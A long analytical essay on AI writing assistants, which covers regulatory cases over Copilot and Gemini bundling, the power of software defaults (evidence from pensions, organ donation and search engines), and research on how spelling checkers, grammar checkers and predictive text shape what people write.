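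The cheaper plan can still be hard to get. *Opting Out of Microsoft 365's Copilot AI* (Tsai, 2025), a blog post with later updates, describes an attempt to renew without Copilot in November 2026. When Tsai cancelled, Microsoft offered two free months of the plan with AI, but not the Classic plan. This is one customer's experience, and a muddled billing record may have contributed.

All these consumer cases concern price and information. If the regulators win, households may get refunds and a clearer way to refuse Copilot, but those who keep it will not gain any influence over how it rewrites their letters. The cases also exclude business subscriptions, so they would not help the warehouse worker.

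A separate British investigation does cover workplaces. In May 2026 the CMA began examining whether bundling, default settings and poor compatibility stop organisations from switching away from Microsoft's business software, including the Copilot features in Word and Outlook. On 16 October it proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status", a designation for firms with entrenched market power and strategic importance, which would let the CMA impose tailored rules on the company. One possible aim, according to *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software* (Salvador, 2026), is to let customers use other AI tools alongside or instead of Copilot. Microsoft says Copilot already works alongside competing services. The consultation closed on 13 November, and the legal deadline for a decision is 13 February 2027 (CMA, *Microsoft's business software ecosystem*, 2026). Any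 rules would need a further process after that.

A US court has restricted defaults for Google's assistant, but only outside Google's own software. After finding that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in September 2025 that it could not sign exclusive contracts to distribute its Gemini app, so it can't pay a phone maker to shut out rival assistants. The final judgment, in December, also limited default contracts to one year. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department cross-appealed in February. The ruling doesn't stop Google from building Gemini into Gmail and Docs, where an office worker is more likely to write with it.

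European competition authorities have dealt more directly with bundling. In September 2025 the European Commission accepted Microsoft's legally binding promise to sell its office suites without Teams at a lower price. A similar remedy might be used for Copilot. In July 2025 Italy's authority opened a case against Meta for placing its AI assistant in WhatsApp without users asking for it.

### Majorities, ministers and borders

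Public control can hurt minorities. *Alignment as Jurisprudence (2026)* observes that the collective constitution involves a kind of majority rule. Group-aware consensus gives some protection, since a group that strongly objects can block a statement, but it protects only groups that the software detects, and the software found two. Suppose that 5% of each group write in a regional dialect and oppose the rule "Always use standard grammar", while everyone else supports it. The score multiplies the two groups' levels of support, giving 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90, and the rule passes easily. A sensible reply is to let the vote set only the default, so that dialect writers can turn the correction off, although this helps only those who find the setting and use it.

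The danger from governments is greater, because a state that can require an assistant to be fair can also require it to be loyal. A system that tests whether an assistant drops complaints could also run China's test questions. In the United States, a new president could replace the 2025 order and change what counts as dogma, so the standard of neutrality for writing tools in federal offices might shift with each administration. Defenders of public control can answer that voters can remove a president but not the head of OpenAI. This is a good answer where elections are free, but it does little for people on the losing side until the next election. A safer course is to confine the state to the equivalent of purity standards, such as requiring vendors to disclose what a rewrite removed, publish test results and let customers connect a rival assistant. Even these rules involve value judgements,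 but they give a minister much less control over what people write.

Products also cross borders more easily than mandates do. Australia and New Zealand responded differently to the same sales practice, though their cultures are more alike than those of most countries that use the same word processor. Vendors can vary their settings by region, as Microsoft did when it kept Claude off by default in Europe. That works for the person writing, but if someone in Leeds emails a colleague in Lyon, one assistant drafts the message under British rules and another summarises it under European rules, and neither public has agreed to both sets of rules.

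The last worry is that a thousand people cannot speak for everyone. That is enough people to measure opinion, since a truly random sample of 1,002 has a margin of error of about three percentage points. The weaker points are who chose the questions and who decided how to use the answers. Huang and colleagues list many decisions they had to make themselves, from the opening statements to the cut-off, and OpenAI's employees decided which participants' preferences to adopt. A company could give a panel more standing by promising in advance either to follow its recommendations or to explain each refusal publicly, and by letting members approve the final wording. For an office assistant, the company would also have to recruit people who mostly receive the emails, including those who never use the assistant.

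## Do people keep the defaults they are given?

Some options help only the people who use them: the dialect writer's off switch, a tone the user can override, an assistant the employer can disable, and a rival model that a regulator makes the vendor allow. The sceptic's reply, that anyone who dislikes the assistant can change it, also depends on people making the change. Economists and psychologists have spent 25 years measuring how often people change the defaults they are given, mostly with pensions and organ donation, and lately with search engines.

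### Why people stay put

Suppose an email program softens every draft unless the writer opens a menu and picks "firm". A clerk who would rather sound firm leaves the setting alone for a year. She may keep putting off finding the menu because there is always an email to answer first. Or she may take the setting as advice, assuming that the vendor or her employer had a reason for it, which researchers call implied endorsement. Or the gentle tone may have become her reference point, so she judges "firm" by what she would give up, and people tend to mind a loss more than they enjoy a gain of the same size.

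The remedy depends on why a clerk keeps the default. If she keeps putting off changing the tone, moving the menu next to the "send" button would help. That would do little if she thinks her employer wants gentle emails. In that case, she needs to hear that nobody at the company ever discussed it. If she has grown used to the gentle tone, she might need to use the firm one for two weeks before she could compare them.

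### Pensions and organ donors

The best-known result concerns 401(k) plans, the retirement savings accounts that American employers offer. Employees traditionally had to sign up for them. In 2001 Madrian and Shea studied a large company that had begun to enrol staff automatically while letting anyone opt out. Participation among employees with 3 to 15 months' service rose from 37% to 86%, according to *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2024), a summary that Madrian co-wrote. Nearly two-thirds of the enrolled employees had changed neither the amount they saved nor how the plan invested it.

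Another employer raised its default contribution from 3% of pay to 6%, the lowest rate that earned the full employer match. Among employees with 15 to 24 months' service, 28% saved 3% of pay and 24% saved 6% under the old default. Under the new one, 4% saved 3% and 49% saved 6%. This is closer to the problem of an assistant's tone, because the default affected how much people saved, not just whether they joined.

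Procrastination explains part of the inertia. In a survey at one large employer, 68% of employees thought they saved too little and 24% planned to save more soon, but only 3% did. When another company made new staff state a choice by a deadline, participation after three months was 28 percentage points higher than under voluntary sign-up. Voluntary sign-up took two and a half years to reach the same rate.

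Johnson and Goldstein (2003) asked people online to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be an organ donor. According to *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021), 82% agreed when donating was the default, 42% when not donating was the default, and 79% when they had to choose with no default. Because nearly as many people agreed with no default as when donating was the default, the opt-in default was apparently holding back people who were willing to donate. But the question was hypothetical, and *The Limits of Defaults* cites a later policy study in which making donation the default did not increase it.

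In a 2019 meta-analysis of 58 studies with 73,675 participants, Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations (d = 0.68). For a yes-or-no choice, a standard conversion puts the odds of choosing an option about 3.4 times higher when it is the default. An option that 50% of people would pick if they had to ask for it would then be chosen by about 77% as the default.

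That average covers very different results. Most of the studies found a positive effect, several found no statistically significant effect, and two found that the default made people less likely to choose that option. Defaults had larger effects when they worked as a recommendation or as the status quo. The ease of staying with the default made no detectable difference, which is some evidence against effort as the main cause. But accounting for all the factors the researchers tested reduced the unexplained variation between studies by only 6.7%, so the average can't predict the effect of a particular default in a word processor.

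### How a strong effect shrinks

White and colleagues thought decision time might explain some of the variation. In one experiment, 122 people each earned an extra ten cents for sorting household goods. Half learned that the money would go to a children's cancer charity unless they clicked a smiley face. The other half learned that they would keep the money unless they clicked. The researchers recorded how long each person took to decide. In later experiments they controlled the time, sometimes allowing only two seconds. Across the series, making donation the default increased giving when people decided quickly, but had little or no effect when they took longer.

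Ten cents is a small stake, and two earlier studies of decision time found no effect, perhaps because even their fastest participants took about 20 seconds. Pension enrolment also fits the theory poorly, since White and colleagues class it as a slow decision, yet it produced one of the largest default effects. This is probably because an employee with fifteen months to decide may spend none of that time thinking about it. By contrast, a writer certainly sees an autocomplete suggestion but may judge it in a second or two.

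Even the pension result looks weaker over a longer period. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, analysed nine 401(k) plans and found that automatic enrolment raises long-run saving by only 0.6% of income. In the four plans for which Beshears and colleagues trace the decline, the estimated effect is 2.2 percentage points based on employees' first year alone. Counting the first five years reduces it to 1.8, because employees who were not enrolled automatically gradually signed up. It falls to 1.5 after subtracting employer contributions that people forfeit by leaving too soon, and to 0.6 after subtracting what they withdraw when they change jobs.

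So about a quarter of the first-year effect remains, although few of these losses come from people deciding that they dislike the default. The same company records do show people rejecting a default that automatically raises their contribution each year. Choi and colleagues found that only 40% of employees with this default let the first increase happen.

A default effect for assistants could also fade, in one of two ways. Suppose the assistant starts on in one office and off in another. After three years, everyone in the second office might have turned it on. The default would then make no difference, but any slant in the assistant would reach both offices. Alternatively, people in the first office might gradually stop using it. A researcher who looked only at the gap between the offices could not tell these outcomes apart. Changing jobs also works differently for assistants. An employee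 who leaves can take her savings out of the old plan, but her new employer's software will usually come with its own defaults.

### Paying people to try Bing

A search engine is more like an embedded assistant than a pension is, because it comes with other software, is free and is easy to replace. For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues recruited 2,354 American desktop users in spring 2024 and had them install a browser extension that recorded their searches for two months. The final analysis covers the 1,461 who stayed to the end and met conditions such as having used one search engine consistently. About 96% of them used Google.

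The researchers divided the Google users at random into four groups:

| Group | People analysed | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Saw instructions for changing their bookmarks |
| Active choice | 149 | Had to say which search engine they wanted as their default, then followed instructions for setting it |
| Default change | 136 | Could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days, and got no reminder to change back |
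| Switch bonus | 1,059 | Could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for two weeks, then had to choose a default |

Allcott and colleagues interpret the results with a model of demand in which two things must happen before anyone leaves a default. The user must be paying attention, and the gain she expects from the alternative must exceed the cost of switching. Let φ be the share of users who never pay attention to the choice, and p the share whose expected gain exceeds the cost. In the long run, the alternative's market share is:

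share = (1 − φ) × p

The researchers estimate that φ, the share of users who never pay attention to the choice, is 34%. Suppose 40% of users would choose the alternative if they thought about it. When it isn't the default, its share would be 0.66 × 0.40, or about 26%. Making it the default would add the inattentive users, raising its share to 0.34 + 0.26, or 60%, even though nobody's preferences had changed. If switching is free and effortless and people's opinions stay the same, the gap between the two shares always equals φ, however good or bad the alternative is.

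The cost of switching was less than half a cent per two-week period. Google is therefore right that switching is easy when it tells critics that competition is "only a click away", but that doesn't help users who never think of switching.

When Google users were asked to choose a search engine, only 1.2% moved to Bing. In the default-change group, 81% accepted $10 to have their default switched to Bing for two days. Two months later, Bing still had 46% of the searches of those who accepted. Almost everyone used a single search engine, so about 37% of the whole group was still on Bing (0.81 × 0.46).

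The researchers asked a random sample of the people who had stayed with Bing why they had done so. In the default-change group, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort, and 38% said they wanted to keep using Bing. If those answers are typical, about 16% of everyone in the group (0.37 × 0.42) were still using Bing two months later only out of inertia. That is only about 21 people out of 136, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

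The bonus group's results help check what people said about themselves in the survey. People in this group had also tried Bing, but they had to choose a search engine at the end. After four weeks, Bing's share was 22% in the bonus group and 40% in the default-change group. The 18-point difference is close to the survey's 16%, though part of it arises because more people accepted the two-day offer than the two-week one.

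A vendor that judges a default by how few people reject it cannot distinguish users who came to like Bing from users who forgot about it.

### Why a choice screen did so little

Requiring people to choose raised agreement to organ donation from 42% to 79%, but it barely affected Google's share. The results differed because many people who had not signed up as donors were willing to donate, whereas most Google users wanted Google, or thought they did. Before the experiment, 61% rated Google a lot better than Bing and 1.3% rated Bing a lot better. A choice screen helps people who already know they would prefer something else. Such people were more common among the Bing users in the study, 14% of whom switched to Google when they had to choose.

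Many Google users had too low an opinion of Bing because they did not use it. After two weeks with Bing, people in the $10 bonus group rated it about half a point higher relative to Google on a five-point scale, which closed roughly a third of the gap. Of those who had accepted the $10 offer, 33% kept Bing when they had to choose again with no money at stake. Asked why, 66% of the bonus users who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it. (People could give more than one reason.)

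Allcott and colleagues then used the model to simulate policies for the American desktop market. A choice screen in Google's Chrome browser would raise Bing's share by only 1.3 percentage points. Making Bing the default in every browser would raise it by 39 points, but would leave many people using a search engine they disliked, a loss the researchers value at $73 per user per year. The most promising policy was to make Bing the default for two weeks and then show a choice screen, which would raise Bing's share by 15 points with almost no loss to users.

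The simulation also shows how much each cause contributes to a default's effect. Among Chrome users, making Bing the default would raise its share from 1.3% to 45.8%. Of that 44.5-point rise, 34 points come from people who never pay attention. The other 10 or so come from people who try Bing, find it better than they expected and keep it.

An employer could copy the two-week trial by letting staff use one supplier's model for two weeks, then another's, and then choose. Giving them a list of model names on the day they get the assistant would be like the choice screen, and would probably achieve as little. Someone who has never knowingly compared Claude with GPT in Word has little reason to leave Copilot's automatic mode.

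Being given a product at work does seem to make people more likely to use it personally. PYMNTS's *The AI You're Given vs. the AI You Chose* attributes a 10-point increase in personal use of Copilot to exposure at work, compared with 4 points for ChatGPT, which people already knew. These figures come from comparing different groups of people, not from an experiment, so part of the increase may reflect the kinds of jobs in which people encounter Copilot.

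In another part of the search experiment, the extension secretly reversed the order of the ordinary results on every Bing page for half of the $10 bonus group, so that the worst came first. These users rated Bing's quality lower than the others did, but the researchers could not detect any effect on whether they kept using it. Their best estimate was a fall of 3.4 percentage points in Bing's share, and the data are consistent with anything from no fall to one of about 9 points. If users can notice that a product is worse and mostly stay anyway, a vendor will learn very little about a slant from cancelled subscriptions.

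The participants were paid survey-takers, younger and better educated than American adults in general. They used their own computers, not ones managed by employers, and the researchers note that this may have led them to underestimate the cost of leaving an institution's defaults. That cost is much more than half a cent for an office worker who needs an administrator's permission to switch.

### Who changes the settings in Word

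Evidence about software settings is thinner, but it also suggests that people keep defaults. In *Do users change their settings?*, the usability researcher Jared Spool (2011) recalls that in the early days of personal computing, he and his colleagues asked people to send in the file where Microsoft Word stored their settings. Several hundred did. Word had more than 150 settings, and fewer than 5% of these users had changed any.

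One of the settings was Word's autosave, which protects a document if the computer crashes. It was off by default, so nearly everyone was working without it. When Spool's team asked some of them why, they assumed it was off for a reason. "Microsoft must know what they are doing," several said. They took the default as an implied endorsement, but contacts at Microsoft told Spool that nobody had chosen it. A programmer had filled the settings file with zeros, which meant "off", and expected somebody to supply the real defaults later. *Setting Software Defaults* (Kesan and Shah, 2013) draws on law, computer science and behavioural economics to examine how such settings should be chosen.

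Programmers and designers were the exception: they had often changed more than 40% of the settings, and some had changed 80%. This may help explain why the people who build software overestimate how much an off switch will achieve. Spool's account is from memory and gives no exact sample size or date. People who know how to find and email a settings file are also probably more confident with computers than most, which should have made changes look more common than they were.

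Microsoft (2011) gave several reasons in its magazine for developers why few users change a default. Some don't know they can, and others don't know where to start. The rest think it isn't worth the trouble or fear breaking something that works.

### Turning off the AI

The best recent figures for AI settings come from the web browser Firefox. After users demanded it, Firefox's developer, Mozilla, added a switch that blocks all the browser's AI features. According to The Next Web's *Firefox’s AI kill switch exists. Only 1% of users have flipped it*, 1% of users have used the switch, another 3% have turned off some of the features, and the rest have left the settings alone. Mozilla's chief executive replied that the choice matters even if few people use it.

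However, people who leave the switch alone aren't necessarily using AI. Mozilla's *How to turn off AI features in Firefox* explains that people can see and use a feature marked "Available", while "Enabled" means that they have opted in. Someone who ignores an available feature doesn't need to block it, so the 96% who changed nothing include people who like the features, people who ignore them and people who have never heard of the switch.

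Ignoring AI seems to be much more common than configuring it. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) covers a British report in which 42% of people said they deliberately limit how much AI they use, mostly because of privacy and security worries. The same report (Devlin and Stilgoe, *AI*) found that most people thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI even if they wanted to. The people surveyed were not Firefox's users, and it is easier to say you limit AI than to do it. Still, the most likely explanation for the gap between this 42% and Firefox's 4% is that people limit AI by not pressing the button and rarely open the settings.

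Low use of Copilot supports this. *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere, but barely anyone bought it* (Vivek, 2026) reported that fewer than 4.5% of commercial Microsoft 365 customers paid for Copilot and that far fewer returned to it each week, though Microsoft's July seat count puts the paying share nearer 7%. Not buying an extra licence is also a default, so these figures are poor evidence that people rejected the assistant. They do show that a vendor can put a button in front of hundreds of millions of people without most of them adopting the assistant.

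Among people who do use an assistant, placement matters a great deal. Ipsos (2026), in a survey with the research group Epoch AI, asked 184 Copilot users how they had reached it. Some 61% had used features built into another Microsoft product, while 42% had gone to Copilot's own site or app. For Google's Gemini, 32% of 264 users had used it inside another product such as Gmail or Docs. (The survey counted AI answers in search results separately.)

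Whether people keep a default may also depend on who wants them to change it. Willis (2014) argued that defaults allowing companies to track people online would be too sticky, while defaults against tracking would be too "slippery" because people would abandon them too easily. Vendors could produce the same imbalance with assistants. If the assistant starts on, the vendor has no reason to remind users how to turn it off. If it starts off, the vendor can ask users to try it every time they open a document, until they tire of the requests and agree. An off-by-default rule would therefore need to limit how often the program may ask.

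### From a setting to a single suggestion

The pension and search findings apply most directly to settings that a person or an administrator chooses once, such as whether the assistant is on, which supplier's model it uses and how gently it rewrites. Most writers will probably leave these settings unchanged, many without having formed an opinion about them. Administrators may behave more like Spool's programmers, since managing settings is their job. Any change they make applies to the whole organisation, including staff who preferred the old setting.

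A suggestion is different because the writer can reject it each time. Autocomplete favours her own words by default, since the grey text disappears if she ignores it and keeps typing. With a summary, a reader who does nothing gets the assistant's version of the thread. For a rewrite, the default depends on the design. Doing nothing keeps her draft if the program shows the new text beside the old and waits, but keeps the assistant's version if the program replaces the draft and offers an "undo" button. In both designs, once she has read the smoother text, she may judge her own draft against it and find it rough.

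The writer is also paying attention, unlike someone who has forgotten a search setting, so we can't use the 34% who never considered their search engine to estimate how many writers accept suggestions blindly. But one condition in Allcott and colleagues' model still applies, which is that a person must expect to gain from the alternative. A writer has no reason to reject a suggestion over an omission she hasn't noticed, just as a Google user who underrated Bing saw no reason to switch.

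How well people can correct for a default without changing it depends on how often they notice its faults. In an invented example, a writer gets 40 suggestions on each of 250 working days, and one in 20 leaves out something she wanted to say, which makes 500 faulty suggestions a year. If she notices and rejects 80% of them, she accepts 100, and the sceptic can fairly say that rejecting suggestions one by one prevents most of the omissions that changing a setting would have prevented. If the omissions are subtle and she notices only 10%, she accepts 450. We can't tell from studies of pensions and search engines which figure is closer to the truth, because it depends on how carefully people read a writing tool's suggestions.

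## Did spelling checkers and predictive text change how people write?

Word processors corrected people's writing long before they could draft it. There are about thirty years of evidence on how carefully people read a built-in tool's advice and whether they minded whose judgement it reflected. The evidence starts with spelling checkers, which seem less opinionated than other office software.

### The list behind the red line

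A spelling checker compares each word in a document with a stored list. If a word isn't on the list, the program marks it and suggests listed words with similar spellings. A basic checker ignores meaning, so it accepts "fined" in "please fined attached". Any values it carries are in the list, since somebody decides which names, regional words and new words belong there.

Early versions of Word checked spelling only when the user asked. Chen (2026), in *In memory of the man who put red and green squiggles*, recalls that Microsoft then added a check that ran whenever the user paused, but it made people wait until it finished, and many turned it off. Tony Krueger, a programmer on the Word team, made the check run in the background and draw red squiggles under doubtful words as people typed. Nearly every word processor now has them. People accepted automatic checking once it stopped interrupting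 them. They similarly rejected Clippy but kept the rest of Office.

Microsoft compiles the word lists for Word's spelling checker and gives little notice of when it will add new words. Office Watch's *Slopaganda is Oxford's 2026 Word of the Year. Microsoft Word disagrees* (2026) describes a test of twelve recent words of the year and shortlisted words in Word's American, British and Australian dictionaries. All three lacked "slopaganda" (propaganda made cheaply with AI) and "microdrama", but included the other ten, such as "rizz" and "brainrot". A writer can add a missing word to her own dictionary in about five seconds, and Outlook and PowerPoint will then recognize it too, but everyone else who types the word will still see it underlined in red.

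General word lists also work poorly for some occupations. Kardell (2026), in *Enhanced Spell Checking on the Web*, points out that chemistry or law students see correct technical terms marked as mistakes, and that so many false alarms make real mistakes easy to overlook. The same word can be accepted in one browser and marked as a mistake in another on the same computer.

A spelling checker can insult people by marking their names as errors. Language Log's *Cupertino Creep hits DC GOP* (2009) noted that Word's first suggestions for Vivek Kundra, an American official born in New Delhi, were "Vive" and "Kendra". In 2024 a British campaign called I Am Not A Typo tested 13,532 names given to children in England and Wales and found that Microsoft's British dictionary flagged 5,492 of them, or 41%. Some of the flagged names were more common than names the dictionary accepted. It rejected Esmae,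 which parents had given to 2,328 girls in five years, but accepted Nigel, which they had given to 36 boys.

The campaign found a similar pattern in Northern Ireland, where the dictionary rejected 1,430 of 3,367 names. Many of the rejected names were Irish in origin, according to The Irish Times' *Popular Irish names deemed typos by 'harmful' autocorrect filters* (2024). Autocorrect also replaces words automatically. A campaign spokesman told the German news agency dpa that it changed the names of two colleagues, Dhruti and Rashmi, to "Dorito" and "Sashimi". One parent told the campaign that they had not chosen the "wrong" name for their child.

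Microsoft declined to comment at first. A year later, BetaNews' *Don't let your child become a victim of autocorrect* reported that the campaign was still waiting for the technology companies to respond and that 43% of names still failed. Microsoft eventually added hundreds of names, using official birth records as a guide, and improved how Word recognises likely names that aren't on its list. When the campaign repeated its test, only 2% of names failed, according to Creative Moment's *I Am Not A Typo campaign prompts Microsoft to update English (UK)*.

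Complaints worked here, though slowly, and it helped that the fault was easy to prove. Each name either gets a red line or doesn't, and hardly anyone would dispute the birth register as a standard. A campaign against softened emails would have neither a clear test nor an agreed standard. The name tests don't show that the red lines changed how anybody wrote; finding that out required watching people use a checker.

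### What proofreaders stopped looking for

In a study published in 2005, Dennis Galletta and colleagues asked 65 students to correct a business letter in Word 2003. The spelling and grammar checker was on for 37 of them and off for 28. The researchers also divided the students into stronger and weaker readers by their verbal scores on university admission tests. The letter contained five examples of each of these:

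- **Flagged errors:** real mistakes that Word marked.
- **False alarms:** correct passages that Word marked as mistakes.
- **Missed errors:** real mistakes that Word did not mark.

With the checker on, both groups corrected more of the errors it flagged, and the weaker readers caught up with the stronger ones. But both groups did worse where it raised false alarms, because they followed its suggestions and introduced errors into correct sentences. In the passage "Bales has proven himself in similar rolls," Microsoft Word treated the surname Bales as a plural and suggested changing "has" to "have", but did not flag "rolls", which should have been "roles".

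Without the checker, the stronger readers found far more of the errors it missed than the weaker readers did. When they used it, they left about twice as many of these errors uncorrected and lost their advantage. They seem to have assumed that text without a squiggle was fine.

CBS News' *Spell-Check Crutch Curtails Correctness* reports overall error counts for the study's 33 undergraduates. Without the software, the stronger readers averaged 5 errors and the weaker ones 12.3. With it, they averaged 16 and 17. The letter had only 15 test items, so the totals probably include mistakes the students introduced. "It's not a software problem, it's a behavior problem," Galletta said. A technical specialist at Microsoft agreed that nobody should accept the checker's suggestions blindly.

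The experiment was small, and the students were correcting a letter someone else had written. People may notice more when the words are their own. Even so, the result is relevant to the sceptic's claim that writers can be trusted to judge each suggestion. The students had a reason to be careful, because the researchers had promised course credit based on how well they did, but they still followed bad advice that a skilled reader could have recognised. They also searched less carefully where the software flagged nothing.

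### Grammar rules with no author's name

A grammar checker has to analyze how words fit together, so a word list isn't enough. Word's older checker worked out the likely role of each word in a sentence and applied fixed rules about agreement, fragments, split infinitives and the passive voice. It often made mistakes. In one test, Word 2003 caught only six of the 20 most common grammatical errors and gave incorrect advice on two of those.

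A bad correction can also change what a sentence claims. Word suggested changing "regression" to "regressions" in "Multiple regression was run", and once the writer accepted that, it suggested changing "was" to "were". Multiple regression is a single statistical method that uses several explanatory factors at once, but "Multiple regressions were run" means that someone ran several analyses. The new sentence is grammatical, so nothing on the screen would warn the writer that it now describes different research.

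In 2002 Tim McGee and Patricia Ericsson called Word "the invisible grammarian" in a critique of its influence on writing classes. They argued that because its grammar checker was on by default on millions of computers, it had more chances to teach grammar than the typical English teacher, and that its teaching went almost unseen. People outside Microsoft could not easily tell where the checker's rules came from. Straaijer tried to find out in *Check your grammar checker* and failed. He reports that the linguist Anne Curzan suspected the programmers of putting the rules in themselves.

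Curzan (2014), in *Checking grammar and grammar checkers*, called Word's checker "arguably the most powerful prescriptive language force in the world". Word had underlined her opening sentence because it used "which" where many style guides prefer "that". A best-selling usage guide reaches a few million people, but Word reached hundreds of millions, who didn't have to look for a book. Its advice also seems neutral because, unlike a guide's, it has no named author for readers to disagree with. Curzan added that many writers don't know how to turn the checker off, or lack the confidence to ignore it.

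This is a good argument that Word had the opportunity to change English, but it doesn't show that English changed. Woollaston, in *The surprisingly subtle ways Microsoft Word has changed how we use language*, likewise describes the program as an invisible hand that has guided writers for 40 years. Some people do say it affected their own writing. One of Straaijer's readers said Word had taught her always to put a comma before "which" and never before "that". But Smith (2016), in *Strategic Error as Style*, found that scholars of writing had largely neglected grammar checkers, which were shaping students' work "in unknown ways".

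Word discouraged the passive voice for years, so the passive is an obvious place to look for an effect. Geoffrey Leech and colleagues (2009), in *Change in Contemporary English*, found that the passive was less common in published British and American writing from the early 1990s than in similar writing from 1961. Lars Hinrichs and colleagues (2015) found that "which" had been giving way to "that" over the same period, and attributed part of the change to advice in usage guides. That suggests prescriptive advice can change written English. But Word 97, which Smith credits with a more effective checker than its rivals had, came out only in 1996, so it could not have started either change. It may have continued or hastened them. To find out, a researcher could look for a sudden change in usage after Microsoft added or removed a particular rule.

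The strongest evidence so far that grammar checkers affect writing is Galletta's finding on false alarms, which concerns a single letter. Nobody seems to have shown that the effect lasts once the checker is turned off.

### Which words count as inclusive

Grammar checkers had occasionally flagged wording on social grounds. Another of Straaijer's readers remembered demonstrating an early version of Office with a sentence about going to the seaside with his wife each year, and getting a warning about sexist language. Microsoft later made such advice a separate set of options in Word's grammar settings, where users could tick boxes for age bias, cultural bias, ethnic slurs, gender bias, gender-specific language, racial bias, sexual orientation bias and socioeconomic bias. Google Docs added similar prompts in 2022, such as one suggesting "property owner" instead of "landlord".

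Inclusive-language tools such as Word's promoted particular values more openly than a spelling checker does. Some conservatives called software that discourages certain words a form of thought control. Dennis Baron, a linguist who studies gender-neutral pronouns, replied that exclusionary language can be even more controlling. But when he tested Word's options on his own writing, he found that they could not check for inclusivity as well as a person could.

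When Baron tested Word, it flagged "men and women" in a passage from his book on pronouns and suggested "people". The change would have erased his point that the gender-neutral pronouns people invented in the 18th and 19th centuries usually covered only men and women. Word also flagged "he/she" in a draft of Virginia Woolf's *Orlando*, at the moment when the hero turns from a man into a woman. It suggested a gender-neutral pronoun but left "himself" unchanged, which would have produced "Then they dressed himself." Baron concluded that he supported sensitivity reading but did not think Word was "sensitive enough to do that".

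A more capable model could address Baron's objection, because it could recognise that a passage was about gender. It wouldn't satisfy people who think a word processor shouldn't comment on such matters at all, and they might mind it more if the comments were harder to dismiss as mistakes. The best defence of Word's version is that users had to turn the checks on, and then saw each flagged word and could ignore the advice. A rewrite button offers neither safeguard if it changes "landlord" to "property owner" while shortening a paragraph.

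### Three suggestions above the keyboard

Predictive text suggests the most likely next words before the writer has chosen any, whereas a spelling checker checks words the writer has already chosen.

In the 2018 paper *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos tested whether predictive text suggestions lean positive or negative and whether this affects what people write. They trained a simple model on restaurant reviews from the website Yelp. It picked the three most likely next words and extended each into a phrase. Since most online reviews are favourable, the researchers used equal numbers of reviews at each star rating from one to five. Even with this balance, the suggested phrases leaned positive. At the start of a sentence, judges found the suggestion more positive than what the original reviewer had written in 164 of 263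 comparisons. One possible reason is that even a one-star review may contain pleasant phrases, such as "a friend recommended this to me".

The researchers then built two versions of the keyboard. Each generated 400 candidate phrases, and a second program favored the more positive ones in one version and the more negative ones in the other. To keep the suggestions relevant, a replacement had to be at least 36% as likely as the phrase it displaced. Thirty-eight people each wrote four reviews of restaurants they had visited, two with each version. Judges scored the positive content of every sentence from 0 to 2.

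Reviews written with the positive keyboard averaged 1.22, compared with 0.98 for the negative one. That gap is about three-quarters of the difference associated with one extra star in the writer's own rating. Negative content did not differ significantly, perhaps because even the "negative" keyboard offered more positive phrases than negative ones. Writers rated the restaurants slightly higher after using either keyboard, and the difference between the two keyboards could easily be chance. The suggestions therefore changed the reviews, but this small experiment gives no clear sign that they changed the writers' opinions of the restaurants.

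Participants also made more favourable comments about the positive keyboard. A vendor that asked customers which keyboard they preferred would probably have shipped the positive one, which made restaurants sound better. One participant noticed the influence and said, "At times I felt like the predictions were guiding my writing."

Suggested replies, the ready-made answers that some email and chat programs show under a message, also lean positive. Hohenstein and colleagues (2023) had pairs of people chat with and without them. The replies made conversations faster and the language more positive, and partners rated each other as closer and more cooperative. But people gave worse ratings to partners they suspected of using suggested replies. Unlike in the restaurant experiment, the suggestions also affect the recipient, because part of the warmth that one person perceives in the other comes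 from the software.

Both keyboards in the 2018 experiment offered suggestions, so the experiment couldn't show what people would have written without them. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020), in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, added a keyboard with no suggestions. In their study, 109 people each wrote captions for 12 photographs on a phone, 1,308 captions in all. The keyboard showed three suggested words all the time, never, or only when the model's confidence was high. The researchers called a word predictable if it would have appeared among the three suggestions before the writer typed its first letter. They applied this test to every caption, including those written without suggestions.

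| When suggestions appeared | Predictable words per caption | Unpredictable words per caption | Total words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 7.93 | 6.69 | 14.62 |
| Always | 8.31 | 5.55 | 13.86 |
| Only when confident | 7.53 | 5.83 | 13.36 |

People used about one fewer unpredictable word per caption when suggestions were always visible. Sometimes they probably substituted a more common word, such as "man" for "hitter", and sometimes they may have skipped a word. For example, someone about to type "on a green tennis court" might see "tennis" suggested after "a", tap it, and leave out "green". An exploratory analysis did find fewer colour words when suggestions were always visible.

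The suggestions themselves seem to have influenced what people said in their captions. The captions were longest when people had to type every letter, but they should have been shortest then if people had only wanted to save effort.

The suggestions also had benefits. Of the captions with typing mistakes, 19% came from the keyboard with constant suggestions and 59% from the one with none. Slower typists gained speed. Participants chose constant suggestions 206 times and no suggestions 20 times when asked which keyboard helped most with accuracy, specificity and speed. They preferred constant suggestions even though the captions they wrote that way left out some detail and the researchers had offered a bonus for the most specific and accurate captions. Arnold and colleagues caution that commercial keyboards may have effects of a different kind or size, and that captions differ from persuasive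 writing.

People are least likely to notice a slant that matches their own view. In *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022), people wrote film reviews while software suggested positive or negative phrases. Most of those who already agreed with the suggestions did not notice the slant until the researchers told them, and some had written more strongly than they intended. Others resisted the suggestions, including one writer who rejected "the movie is just boring" and wrote that it "did get boring to watch". Even this writer reached their own sentence by editing an opinion the software had suggested.

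Suggestions can also affect what people choose to write about. Poddar and colleagues (2023) asked 200 people to introduce themselves with help from a model that favoured one of three topics: work, interests or hospitality. The topics people discussed suggested that the model's bias had some influence. A check for false or offensive suggestions would miss this kind of bias, because none of the topics is more correct than the others.

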